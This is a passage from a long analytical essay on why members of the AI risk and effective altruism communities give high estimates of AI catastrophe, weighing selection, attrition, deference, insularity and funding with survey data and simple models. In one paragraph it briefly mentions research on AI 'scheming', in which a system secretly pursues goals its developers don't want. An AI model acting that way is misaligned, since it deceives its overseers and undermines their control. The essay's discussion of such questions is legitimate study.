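Suppose 10,000 engineers hear the AI doom argument and 5% of them put the risk above 20%. If 20% of these 500 worried engineers join the community, but only 1% of the other 9,500 do, the community has 100 worried members and 95 others. Worried engineers then make up 51% of the community, compared with 5% of everyone who heard the argument, although nobody has changed their mind. If 10% of the worried members and 40% of the others later leave, the worried share rises to 61%.

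| Stage | Risk above 20% | Lower risk | Share above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the argument | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Joined | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| Stayed | 90 | 57 | 61% |

The share of members who were already inclined to worry depends on how much more likely such people are to join than others, and the size of the community makes no difference. If 2% of them and 0.1% of everyone else joined, instead of 20% and 1%, the community would be a tenth as large but the share would be the same.

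Much less selection than this may be enough to explain the real gap between insiders and outsiders. About 38% of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with three-quarters of the respondents in Epoch AI's forecasting survey. Selection alone would produce that difference if people with high estimates were about five times as likely as others to take part. That ratio is plausible, given how worried Nate Soares's audience at Harvard was before anyone had spoken.

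Influence could produce the same share of worried members. Suppose that 195 engineers join for reasons unrelated to AI, such as friendship or an interest in charity. About 10 of them will be worried on arrival. If 90 of the other 185 then change their minds, 51% of members will again put the risk above 20%. A survey taken at that point would give the same result for both this community and the one in the table.

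Even if selection accounts for the whole gap by gathering worried people in one place, it doesn't explain why 500 engineers were worried to begin with.

### Which arguments people look for

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that selection had distorted both the arguments about AI and the community that discusses them. He took the danger seriously, putting the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10%, but he criticized people who put it at 70% or 80%.

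In Sempere's view, a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had worked as hard on arguments that it isn't. A fellow member of the Samotsvety forecasting group compared this to Christian theology. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so its defenders have answers ready for most objections and sincerely feel that they win the debate. The colleague also pointed out that defenders of evolution have a similar stock of answers to creationists. Having more prepared arguments therefore doesn't show that a side is wrong, but it does make winning debates weaker evidence that the side is right.

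The imbalance arises because people who find the argument absurd work on something else. A neuroscientist or engineer who puts the risk at one in a million is unlikely to spend years writing about it. If asked for their reasons, such people will probably give objections that specialists have already answered, though with years of work they might have built a much stronger case. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed, who had to improvise their replies, were in this position.

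Individual conversations can make the imbalance worse. Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer rejects the argument for a different reason, and that they could persuade each one by addressing that reason. A well-prepared believer can win ten such conversations in a row by answering one objection in each, even though the ten objections together might have outweighed the believer's case.

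Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to see AI as more dangerous, and he suspected social pressure. He was uneasy about a rationality camp for teenagers that he had taken part in, because taking people away from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. An instructor told him that the camp had since tried to reduce the problem. Both complaints are about the community's influence on people, but selection is also involved in the first, since people choose whether to move to the Bay Area.

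The fullest reply in the comments came from someone who worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This commenter thought that rationalists and effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than religious apologists do. The commenter also thought the debate was old enough for an imbalance of effort to matter less, because searching ten times as hard gives a side a large advantage when people are looking for the tenth argument, but little when they are looking for the thousandth. The commenter believed that critics might even have made more effort in total, though most of it was shallow, as in newspaper columns.

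Sempere answered that the institute paid someone to communicate its case, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the opposite. The commenter pointed to a published list of reasons to worry less. The commenter also warned that no honest believer could persuade Sempere if he suspected those who argued mostly for doom of hiding evidence, and those who gave arguments on both sides of not really believing in doom. Sempere replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding anything, and that medieval scholars had produced many proofs of God without a conspiracy. He said he would discount vague arguments, but that a mathematical proof or his own observation of AI systems could still change his mind.

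AI systems have changed so much since 2023 that both sides keep finding new arguments, which weakens the reply about diminishing returns. But working systems now also provide evidence, which makes the filter on theoretical arguments less important. The filter also can't explain all the disagreement. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration deliberately recruited one side for its concern, and the sceptics on the other side studied the case at length and remained unconvinced.

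A reader can try to correct for the filter. One commenter, who worked at 80,000 Hours, found the arguments of very worried experts persuasive but lowered the resulting probability to about 5% because of problems like those Sempere described. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the correction should be, for example whether a 40% estimate should become 20% or 4%.

### What kind of people join?

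If the community attracts worriers, its members might be unusually anxious. Psychologists measure this tendency as neuroticism, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. The two surveys that have measured it in the community produced conflicting results.

The higher figure comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference on neuroticism. The company suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion might help draw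 people to these causes.

The 2018 EA Survey of effective altruists found nearly the opposite. About 1,500 respondents completed a short Big Five personality questionnaire. Men in the movement were less neurotic than other men of the same age, by 0.39 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 30 and 0.37 among those aged 31 to 40. A difference of 0.39 is modest. It means that a randomly chosen young man from the general population would be more neurotic than one from the movement about 61% of the time.

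The EA Survey's comparison is better, because neuroticism varies with age and sex and the movement is young and mostly male. AE Studio's comparison group appears to have contained only Brazilians. The surveys also used different questions and were six years apart, so each result could be accurate for its own respondents. Together they give little support to the idea that anxious people are drawn to the subject, but they can't rule it out, because anxious people might join and leave before they are surveyed.

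There is better evidence that the community attracts people who enjoy thinking. The 2018 survey measured "need for cognition", a liking for difficult and abstract thinking, and respondents averaged 4.35 out of 5. They scored higher than samples of the British and American public, and their larger share of men could not easily explain the whole difference. This fits the suggestion that a style of reasoning makes the doom argument convincing, because people who like abstract arguments would be more likely to join and readier to follow one. But engineers and mathematicians outside the movement probably enjoy abstract thought too, and the survey didn't compare respondents with them.

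Within the movement, personality only weakly predicts which causes people support. People who scored lower on empathic concern and perspective-taking were slightly more likely to favour long-term causes over present human needs. Personality could still be important in determining who joins, because a trait that nearly all members share can't explain much about the differences between them.

AE Studio also compared its two groups and found that the effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations each. They placed more value on compassion and less on personal liberty. About 80% of them called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. Fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk. The differences between the groups can't explain why people join the AI risk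 community, because both groups are already in or around it.

The alignment researchers who responded may not have been typical. One reader gave up on the questionnaire because it was long and seemed to ask irrelevant questions, and suspected that those who finished it were junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their research and about 75% had done alignment research for more than a year. Most respondents were therefore unlikely to be casual participants, but few may have been senior researchers.

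### Young, male and well educated

The 2024 EA Survey gives a broader picture of the movement. Of its 2,078 respondents, 69% were men and 75% were white. The median age was 31, and the median respondent had joined at 24. About 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. Almost 30% of the 1,652 who named a university had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked in the world. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists, so the survey's organisers cannot check how representative the respondents are, but they suspect that less committed people were less likely to take part.

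The community recruits from a much narrower group than the general population, which makes these figures less striking. Men made up 84% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. According to a comment on that survey, men also make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, so the researchers were about as male as the professions many of them came from. The concentration at leading universities has a similar explanation. The movement has put much of its recruiting effort into places such as Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard, so the concentration does not show that students there were already worried about AI.

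The sex ratio slightly affects the movement's priorities. In *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI the top priority. At those rates, AI would be the top priority for 18.6% of a group that is 70% men, and for 16% of a group with equal numbers of men and women. A more balanced movement would therefore have had less support for AI by under three percentage points, assuming that the women who joined had the same views as the women already there.

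None of these surveys includes the most useful comparison group: people who heard the doom argument, had the ability and opportunity to join the community, and chose not to. Without them, a survey can show that members differ from the public, but not which differences led them to join.

### Do members change after joining?

Some people clearly do change their minds. In the talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, recalled that on her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger who was hosting her told her to stop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced but said she would think about it, and she went on to spend much of her career on the subject. Her case counts against the idea that the community selects people who already believe in the risk, although she was already more open to the argument than someone who would have laughed at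 it.

The EA Survey is the best source of data from a larger sample. It measures which causes respondents think should get the movement's resources, not their p(doom), so a growing preference for AI as a cause is imperfect evidence of growing fear.

In 2024, engagement with the effective altruism movement was the strongest predictor of a person's priorities among roughly 1,850 respondents (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). Highly engaged people would give 39% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, including AI, and 30% to causes that help people alive today. Less engaged people would give 30% and 46%, respectively.

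Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* shows a sharper division in 2022. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to long-term causes and 13% only to causes that help people today. Less engaged respondents were almost evenly divided, at 26% and 31%.

These results are consistent with the movement influencing its members, since the people who have heard the most of its arguments agree with them most. But in a comment on *EA Survey 2018 Series*, one of the survey's authors explained why the results don't prove influence. People might change their minds as they become more involved, but those who favour other causes might also leave because supporters of long-term causes get more recognition. A third factor, such as a taste for abstract ideas, might make people both more involved and more interested in AI.

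A further problem is that the survey's top level of engagement covers people who help to lead a group or work for an organisation within the movement. A reader of Elsey and Moss objected that someone who earns money elsewhere and donates it to fight malaria would count as less engaged, however committed they were. Organisations that work on AI also tend to hire people who think AI matters. Part of the link between engagement and concern about AI could come from how the survey measures engagement and who gets hired.

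The 2019 survey measured change more directly. Of the 1,944 people who said whether their main cause had changed since they joined, 42% said it had. Of those who had switched, 57% had started with global poverty, and 54% now chose the long-term future and existential risk when they had to pick one broad cause. Roughly 22% of everyone who answered had therefore changed cause and ended up putting long-term risks first. Rethink Charity also found that highly engaged people were more likely to have switched, which is hard to explain if they arrived with their present views.

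The 54% figure is approximate for several reasons. Respondents had to remember what they had cared about years earlier. The survey did not directly ask which cause they had moved to, so the analysts inferred it from a separate question with only a few broad choices. Some people counted in the figure may have switched between two long-term causes, for example from preventing pandemics to AI. The category also covers all existential risks, not just AI. Even so, the figure is too large for the movement's support for long-term causes to come entirely from people who already favored them when they joined.

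It is also too small to show that influence explains everyone's choice of cause. Of the people who chose the long-term future, 45% had not changed cause and presumably favoured it from the start. In a smaller survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, Elsey and Moss asked whether people would have got involved if the movement had largely ignored the cause that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, but 31.5% thought they probably would not have, so the movement's choice of causes may have determined whether nearly a third of members joined.

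The best evidence of real change comes from a small group who answered twice. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched the answers of 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 people (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven (3.8%) lowered it from that level. If moves in both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 100,000 tries. The change was less clear for the single top priority, where 24 people moved to AI and 13 moved away from it.

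Selective joining can't explain these changes, because the same people gave both sets of answers. But the movement may not have caused them either. In those two years AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and well-known scientists were warning about AI in the press. People outside the movement may have become more interested in AI too, and the study included no outsiders for comparison. The 184 were also less than a tenth of those who answered in 2015, and people who disliked the movement's turn towards AI were less likely to fill in a second questionnaire.

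### People who leave

If people who disagree with the community leave it, the community becomes more worried even if no one else joins or changes their mind. Surveys of current members are bad at detecting this because they don't include the people who left.

Disagreement about causes seems to drive some people away. In the 2019 survey, it was the second most common reason people gave for becoming less interested in the movement over the previous year. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, reported a more recent result in the comments on the EA Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Among members dissatisfied with the movement, 22% mentioned its choice of causes and 16% specifically mentioned its focus on AI, existential risk or the far future. The two groups overlapped heavily.

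Dissatisfied people don't always leave. The author who commented on the 2018 results knew many people who had talked about leaving over the movement's priorities but none who had left. But a reader of the 2020 results knew many who had lost interest because the movement seemed to be replacing concrete good with speculation. Both people could be describing their own friends accurately.

Moss's comment was part of a dispute over whether effective altruists favour work on AI risk. AE Studio's respondents considered global health and animal welfare more promising, although they expected the rest of the community to prefer AI. Moss objected that the EA Survey, with a much larger sample, put AI level with global poverty overall and ahead of it among highly engaged people. AE Studio had intended its survey for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, which would have excluded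 many of the strongest supporters of work on AI risk. The movement's apparent opinion depends heavily on whom a survey counts as a member.

Existing data could give a rough idea of how many dissenters leave. The survey's analysts have suggested comparing how many people say they switched cause with how the causes favored by each year's recruits changed over time. Suppose global poverty was the main cause for 60% of the people who joined in one year, but for only 40% of those who remained five years later. If reported switching accounted for only half of this 20-point fall, departures would be the most likely explanation for the rest. But different members of the group answer the survey each year, so some of the fall could be due to who happened to take part.

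### Following the same people

A study that separated the effects of who joins, who leaves and who changes their mind would have to begin before people joined. Researchers could question several thousand students when they first signed up for a talk or a mailing list about AI risk, and ask each for their p(doom), defined as the probability of a specific outcome by a specific date. They would then question the same students every year, whether they joined, left or never came back.

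The results could divide the gap between members and outsiders into parts. Suppose that the study produced these averages, and that the estimates of people who never joined stayed the same throughout:

| Group | When asked | Average p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | At the start | 6% |
| Joined later | At the start | 18% |
| Joined and stayed | At the start | 22% |
| Joined and stayed | Three years later | 30% |

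After three years, members' risk estimates would be 24 percentage points higher than those of people who never joined. Twelve of those points would exist before anyone joined, because future members already gave 18%, compared with 6% for people who never joined. Another four would come from less worried members leaving, since those who stayed had started at 22%. The remaining eight would come from people changing their minds while they were members.

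The community might not have caused even those eight points. If non-members also became more worried over the three years, news about AI probably caused part of the change. People who are about to become more worried may also be more likely to stay. Researchers could address both problems if an oversubscribed course on AI risk chose its students by lottery. The winners and losers would start with the same average views, so any lasting difference between them would come from the course and the friends and opportunities that followed from it. The researchers would have to keep questioning those who dropped out, because excluding them would bring back the selection effect.

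## Do community norms and social ties strengthen the belief?

Spending time in the AI risk community probably makes people more convinced of the AI doom argument, but nobody has measured by how much. Members read the same books, borrow estimates from a few admired thinkers, and often work, live and socialise together. These habits would strengthen almost any shared belief, true or false. Members also argue constantly and have paid people to criticise their views, which should weaken beliefs that can't withstand it.

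### How a newcomer absorbs the belief

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues begin their 2024 study of the community with an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, and chooses a career in reducing AI risks. Later, while building language models at a technology company, the student realises that one community has influenced most of these decisions, although nobody in the story has used deception or pressure.

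The first influence is the reading list. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described a small canon that includes Bostrom's book, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Someone who starts with these books will first read most objections as described by people who reject them. The forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions, even if they noticed that they were confused by the reasoning.

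Newcomers also learn a vocabulary. Members ask one another about their "timelines", meaning when they expect AI to reach a level such as human ability, and their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. A newcomer can answer "never" or "0.1%", but after hearing the questions every week, they will start to think it normal to have a number for catastrophe. If most of the numbers they hear are between 10% and 50%, an answer of 0.1% will seem eccentric. Technical terms have a similar effect. "Instrumental convergence" is shorthand for an argument with several steps, so people can use the conclusion without going through the steps again.

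Up and down votes on LessWrong and the EA Forum affect which posts newcomers read, and votes from users with a record of popular contributions count for more. If worried members vote partly according to whether they agree, newcomers will see more worried posts than they would if members voted only on quality. Both sites try to limit this by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. Nobody seems to have tested whether sceptical posts still do worse than worried posts of the same quality.

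Finally, newcomers make friends within the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some rationalists and effective altruists almost exclusively live with, date and talk online to one another. Someone whose flatmates and colleagues all expect disaster has more to lose by openly disagreeing. If several people keep their doubts quiet for this reason, each will think they are the only one who has them.

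Friendship can also weaken the belief, since people often admit doubts to friends that they would hide from strangers. People can also enjoy the company without accepting the doctrine. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

### Fear before understanding

After a few months in the online rationalist community, one newcomer described being "quite freaked out" by other members' despair. The newcomer thought it wise to worry "when people who are smarter than you start getting scared", even without fully understanding the danger. Such deference can be sensible, as when a visitor to a chemistry laboratory sees everyone run for the door and follows without first asking why.

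The newcomer listed nine assumptions that seemed to lie behind the despair, said most were far from proven, and invited people to defend them. After someone answered point by point, the newcomer accepted four of the assumptions and mostly accepted two more, but still doubted the orthogonality thesis and couldn't see why people were so hopeless.

Yudkowsky also replied, and called his comment "a minor token of how much you're missing". Another user called this rude. The newcomer agreed that it felt rude, but said Yudkowsky's essays had changed their life.

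In this case the newcomer was afraid before examining the arguments and so expected them to be good, which could have made weak arguments more persuasive. But the newcomer also publicly rejected some of the arguments, and members criticised their most admired thinker to his face. The community may well have influenced the newcomer's beliefs, but it didn't demand agreement.

### Where people get their estimates

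Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022) argues that few people who give a date for advanced AI have worked it out for themselves, and asks them to be more open about whose opinions they have borrowed. Clarke suspected that members of the AI risk community were treating one another's dates as independent evidence when all of them came from the same ten or so people. He thought p(doom) estimates probably had the same problem.

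In 2018, according to one commenter, more than a dozen people said that AI would very soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of them and traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later. Deference had spread a true belief quickly, but the dozen or more people who repeated it represented at most a few independent judgements.

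Clarke and a colleague then asked forum users to name the three people they deferred to most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* reports the 91 responses. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. They next most often named Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo (who later led the *AI 2027* project) and Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of Open Philanthropy). The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions, so the list had fewer independent sources than names.

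Many respondents named themselves, which is encouraging, but some may have overstated their independence. One later wrote that they might have claimed an independent view when they really had confusion, intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. The survey was open to anyone on the forums, and it asked about dates, not the chance of disaster.

People can defer without noticing. If a respected researcher says that AI will reach human level in five years and gives three technical reasons, a listener may think the reasons persuaded them, even though they would have accepted three bad reasons from the same person. Another commenter on Clarke's post thought that most apparently technical evidence persuades people partly because they trust its source. The opposite error, "anti-deference", also came up in the discussion. If Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic,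 says that deep learning can't lead to human-level AI, members who don't take him seriously may respond by expecting it even sooner.

Members also dispute who deserves deference. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, warned against relying heavily on Yudkowsky, who by then thought misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010. Defenders replied that he had recognised the importance of AI long before most experts. Both points can be true because, as one commenter pointed out, a thinker can be unusually good at finding important ideas without being good at putting probabilities on them.

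### What a hundred opinions are worth

A standard formula in statistics shows how much information borrowed opinions add. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

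This number is the effective sample size. For 100 people whose errors have a correlation, *r*, of 0.5, it is 100 divided by 50.5, or about two. Averaging cancels out people's separate mistakes but not the ones they share. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two in this example.

| Correlation between errors | 100 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
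|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula also gives a sensible answer when people simply copy. If 100 people split into five groups of 20, and each group exactly copies a different one of five independent estimates, the average correlation between two people is about 0.19 and the effective sample size is five.

Nobody has measured how correlated people's errors in estimating p(doom) are, and measuring this would be hard because nobody knows the right answer. But even a low correlation would make a group's estimates much less informative than its size suggests. The 59 people at the 2026 summit on existential risk, whose median estimate was 25%, would be equivalent to about nine independent judges at a correlation of 0.1, and about two at 0.5.

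This is a reason to trust the 25% less, but not to think it is too high. Deference makes a group's estimates more alike, and it raises them only if the admired thinkers are more worried than their followers would otherwise be. People who copied Christiano in 2022 would have ended up much less worried than those who copied Yudkowsky.

But counting the same evidence twice can push estimates up. Suppose someone gives a claim even odds of being true, then hears from three friends who each put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor. If the friends also started from even odds and learned different things, the listener should multiply their odds, which gives 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three read the same essay, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%. One of Clarke's readers proposed a survey to test how effective altruists adjust their estimates after hearing someone else's. No one seems to have run it, although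 many participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected their estimates to move with those of their peers.

### An "epistemic community"

The study by Ahmed and colleagues, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It asks how the community develops and sustains itself. The researchers started by looking at who received grants from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They then examined the community's practices at what they call four sites, which Princeton CITP lists in its summary:

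- **Forums and career advice.** People discuss AI risk online, and 80,000 Hours directs them to jobs working on it.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Research papers.** Much of the work appears first on forums, without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for work on questions they have chosen.

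Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other at these sites. For example, a forecast that danger will come soon gives people a reason to change careers, and those who do may write the next forecasts and judge the next prizes. They conclude that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused, and that outsiders therefore need to understand the culture to evaluate its claims.

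The study describes a way for belief to sustain itself, but doesn't show how strong the effect is. The researchers didn't measure anyone's p(doom) before and after joining, and they chose not to examine rival communities in depth. Without a comparison, it is hard to know what is unusual about this community. Climate scientists also have shared texts, job networks, forecasts and prizes, and their main conclusions are correct.

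Ahmed also criticized the community on Overthink, calling its fears speculative and saying that institutions had fallen for "hype". The account of how the community works doesn't depend on that judgement. Ahmed also said that most interviewees were very earnest, which counts against the idea that members only pretend to be afraid.

### Two closed circles

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured one kind of social tie, co-authorship, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected about 102,000 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety (such as alignment and robustness) or AI ethics (such as bias and fairness). They assigned authors to one camp if their papers matched only that camp's keywords, and counted the rest as mixed.

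They found that 83.1% of ties between authors were within a single camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors' ties and 68.2% for ethics authors' ties. The overall figure can be higher than both because a tie between the camps lowers each camp's figure but is counted only once in the total. All three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining authors from different camps.

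That arithmetic leaves no room for ties to mixed authors, so the 83.1% apparently excludes them, even though mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. If the single-camp authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half of their ties would still have stayed within one camp. The separation is real, but smaller than "over four out of five collaborations" suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. Most of this dependence comes from a few people writing a great many papers, which would happen without any hostility between the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random.

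AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work mostly within their own groups, yet many ethics researchers reject the doom argument. Insularity alone therefore can't explain belief in doom. At most, it strengthens what a group already thinks.

*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes the appeal of such a circle on the other side, among critical scholars at Stanford. Its authors had felt alienated among computational AI researchers before they found this group. One of them hosted a reading group there on a paper that traces modern AI to eugenic ideas, and they later asked why it had felt so much better than their usual research settings. They partly credited the participants from different disciplines, who took less for granted. But they had also found mentors with similar experiences and a place where others respected their concerns, much like what Ahmed's interviewees wanted from the AI safety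 community.

Co-authorship doesn't measure belief. An engineer who makes image classifiers more robust can count as a safety author without having any opinion about extinction. People also write together because they share a supervisor, an office or a method. The study also left out forum posts and company reports, where many of the people most worried about doom publish.

### Outside the universities

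AI safety researchers developed their ideas largely outside universities, partly because academics were unreceptive. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another academic, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. The community responded by creating its own forums, training programmes and research organisations. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad describes the resulting movement as often driven more by blogs and forum posts than by scholarship.

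Publishing outside peer review has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years" elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

Krueger has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, some that they were too busy, and others that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last answer is the most worrying, because a colleague who accepts the same premises is unlikely to notice a mistake in them. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, makes this problem worse by admitting only people who have earned "significant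 trust" from existing members, which working on alignment professionally doesn't guarantee.

Insularity can also affect how researchers interpret experiments. Transformer quotes a paper by critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expected superintelligence soon. The critics feared that such authors might read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as researchers who taught sign language to apes did in the 1970s. The critics took the danger of scheming seriously and wanted stronger evidence.

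*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for signs of outside scrutiny. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, but nine seriously discussed uncertainty or limitations. The sample is tiny, one person coded it, and the study didn't compare these papers with other machine-learning papers, which may be no better.

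The isolation may also vary by discipline. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the survey probably missed the most isolated people in both fields.

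The community now has closer contact with universities. Saphra called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. If isolation had mainly sustained the belief, this contact should have weakened it. There is no sign of that so far, although AI has advanced so much in the same period that any weakening would be hard to see.

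### Paying for the other side

The community has offered to pay people to attack its beliefs, which it would be unlikely to do if it simply enforced them. In September 2022, the Future Fund announced an AI Worldview Prize, with up to $1.5 million for an argument that greatly changed its views. The fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AI and suffer an existential catastrophe, assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2070. Entrants could win by persuading the fund to raise or lower this estimate by a large amount.

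FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline for entries, and the fund dissolved. Open Philanthropy then held a smaller contest and in 2023 divided $225,000 among six essays. Most gave reasons to worry less. One argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, and another argued that AI systems were unlikely to become deceptive by default.

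These prizes are good evidence that leading funders wanted to hear objections, but weaker evidence that objections change minds, since judges can admire an essay without changing their own estimates. The Future Fund's contest would have been a better test, because it tied the largest payments to how much the fund's own probability estimates changed. Both contests also came from funders that already took the risk seriously.

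The community also makes regular room for criticism, which it would not do if it wanted to protect recruits from doubt. Effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work. The EA Forum's page on *AI safety* lists counterarguments by Katja Grace and Ben Garfinkel. In 2020, long before most people had heard the doom argument, 80,000 Hours published in full a long interview with Garfinkel about weaknesses in the argument's classic versions, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

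However, most of these critics are members of the community or close allies. They know the arguments well, which makes their objections better, but they also tend to share assumptions that an outsider might question. A newcomer who reads only Grace and Garfinkel may conclude that reasonable estimates of the risk run from 5% to 95% and never seriously consider 0.1%.

Members also try to separate their own views from those they hold because others do. On the EA Forum, an "independent impression" is the view a person would hold if they considered other people's arguments but ignored what those people believe. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one participant gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and added that deferring to other experts would not make the expected date much later. Readers could avoid counting the same opinion many times if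 everyone reported their estimates with and without deference, but many don't, which is why Clarke complained.

### Disagreement inside the community

Members' estimates of the risk vary widely, and they would probably be more alike if the pressure to conform were strong. Answers at the 2026 summit ranged from 5% to 95%, and even the safety experts interviewed in McLean's study disagreed about whether a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat. Social pressure may still affect which answers seem respectable, for example by making it awkward to say 0.1% in a community that accepts anything from 5% to 95%.

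Members also disagree about what to do. In mechanistic interpretability, a popular research method, researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the surge partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. His complaint is evidence of open disagreement, but if he is right, a few influential people can also set the direction for many others.

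Some effective altruists think the debate about priorities has ended too soon. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* objects to 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI, which its author took to mean that the organisation considered the search for the best cause finished. The author had recently gone to an effective altruist retreat expecting hard questions about which charities work best, but almost everyone else there worked on AI, and some asked whether any charities worked at all. People who favour other causes can still say so, but they have fewer colleagues to discuss those causes with.

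Tolerance also has limits when disagreement leads to action. After three people from one forecasting organisation became involved in a new AI startup, casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that such organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. casebash considered it valuable to employ people with different views, because they counter bias, but only if less worried colleagues don't use what they learn to speed up AI. An employer who took this advice might start to treat an applicant's low concern about AI as a warning sign. The organisation's forecasts would then come from a more worried group, even if nobody there felt pressure to change their mind.

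## What part do status, careers and money play?

Money has made the AI risk community much larger and may bias what some members believe, but there is little sign that many of them are only pretending to believe it. Critics who say that people fear AI doom because it pays often combine three claims that each need separate evidence.

One claim is that people profess a fear they don't feel. If so, they should sound calmer in private than in public, drop the subject when the rewards stop, and avoid acting on the professed fear whenever that would require a sacrifice.

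Another possibility is that the fear is sincere but biased by rewards. A researcher whose salary, friends and reputation depend on the danger may accept arguments for it too easily and stop looking for flaws too soon. Good evidence of this would be that people's estimates of the risk rise after they get a job or grant in AI safety, and rise more than those of similar applicants who were rejected.

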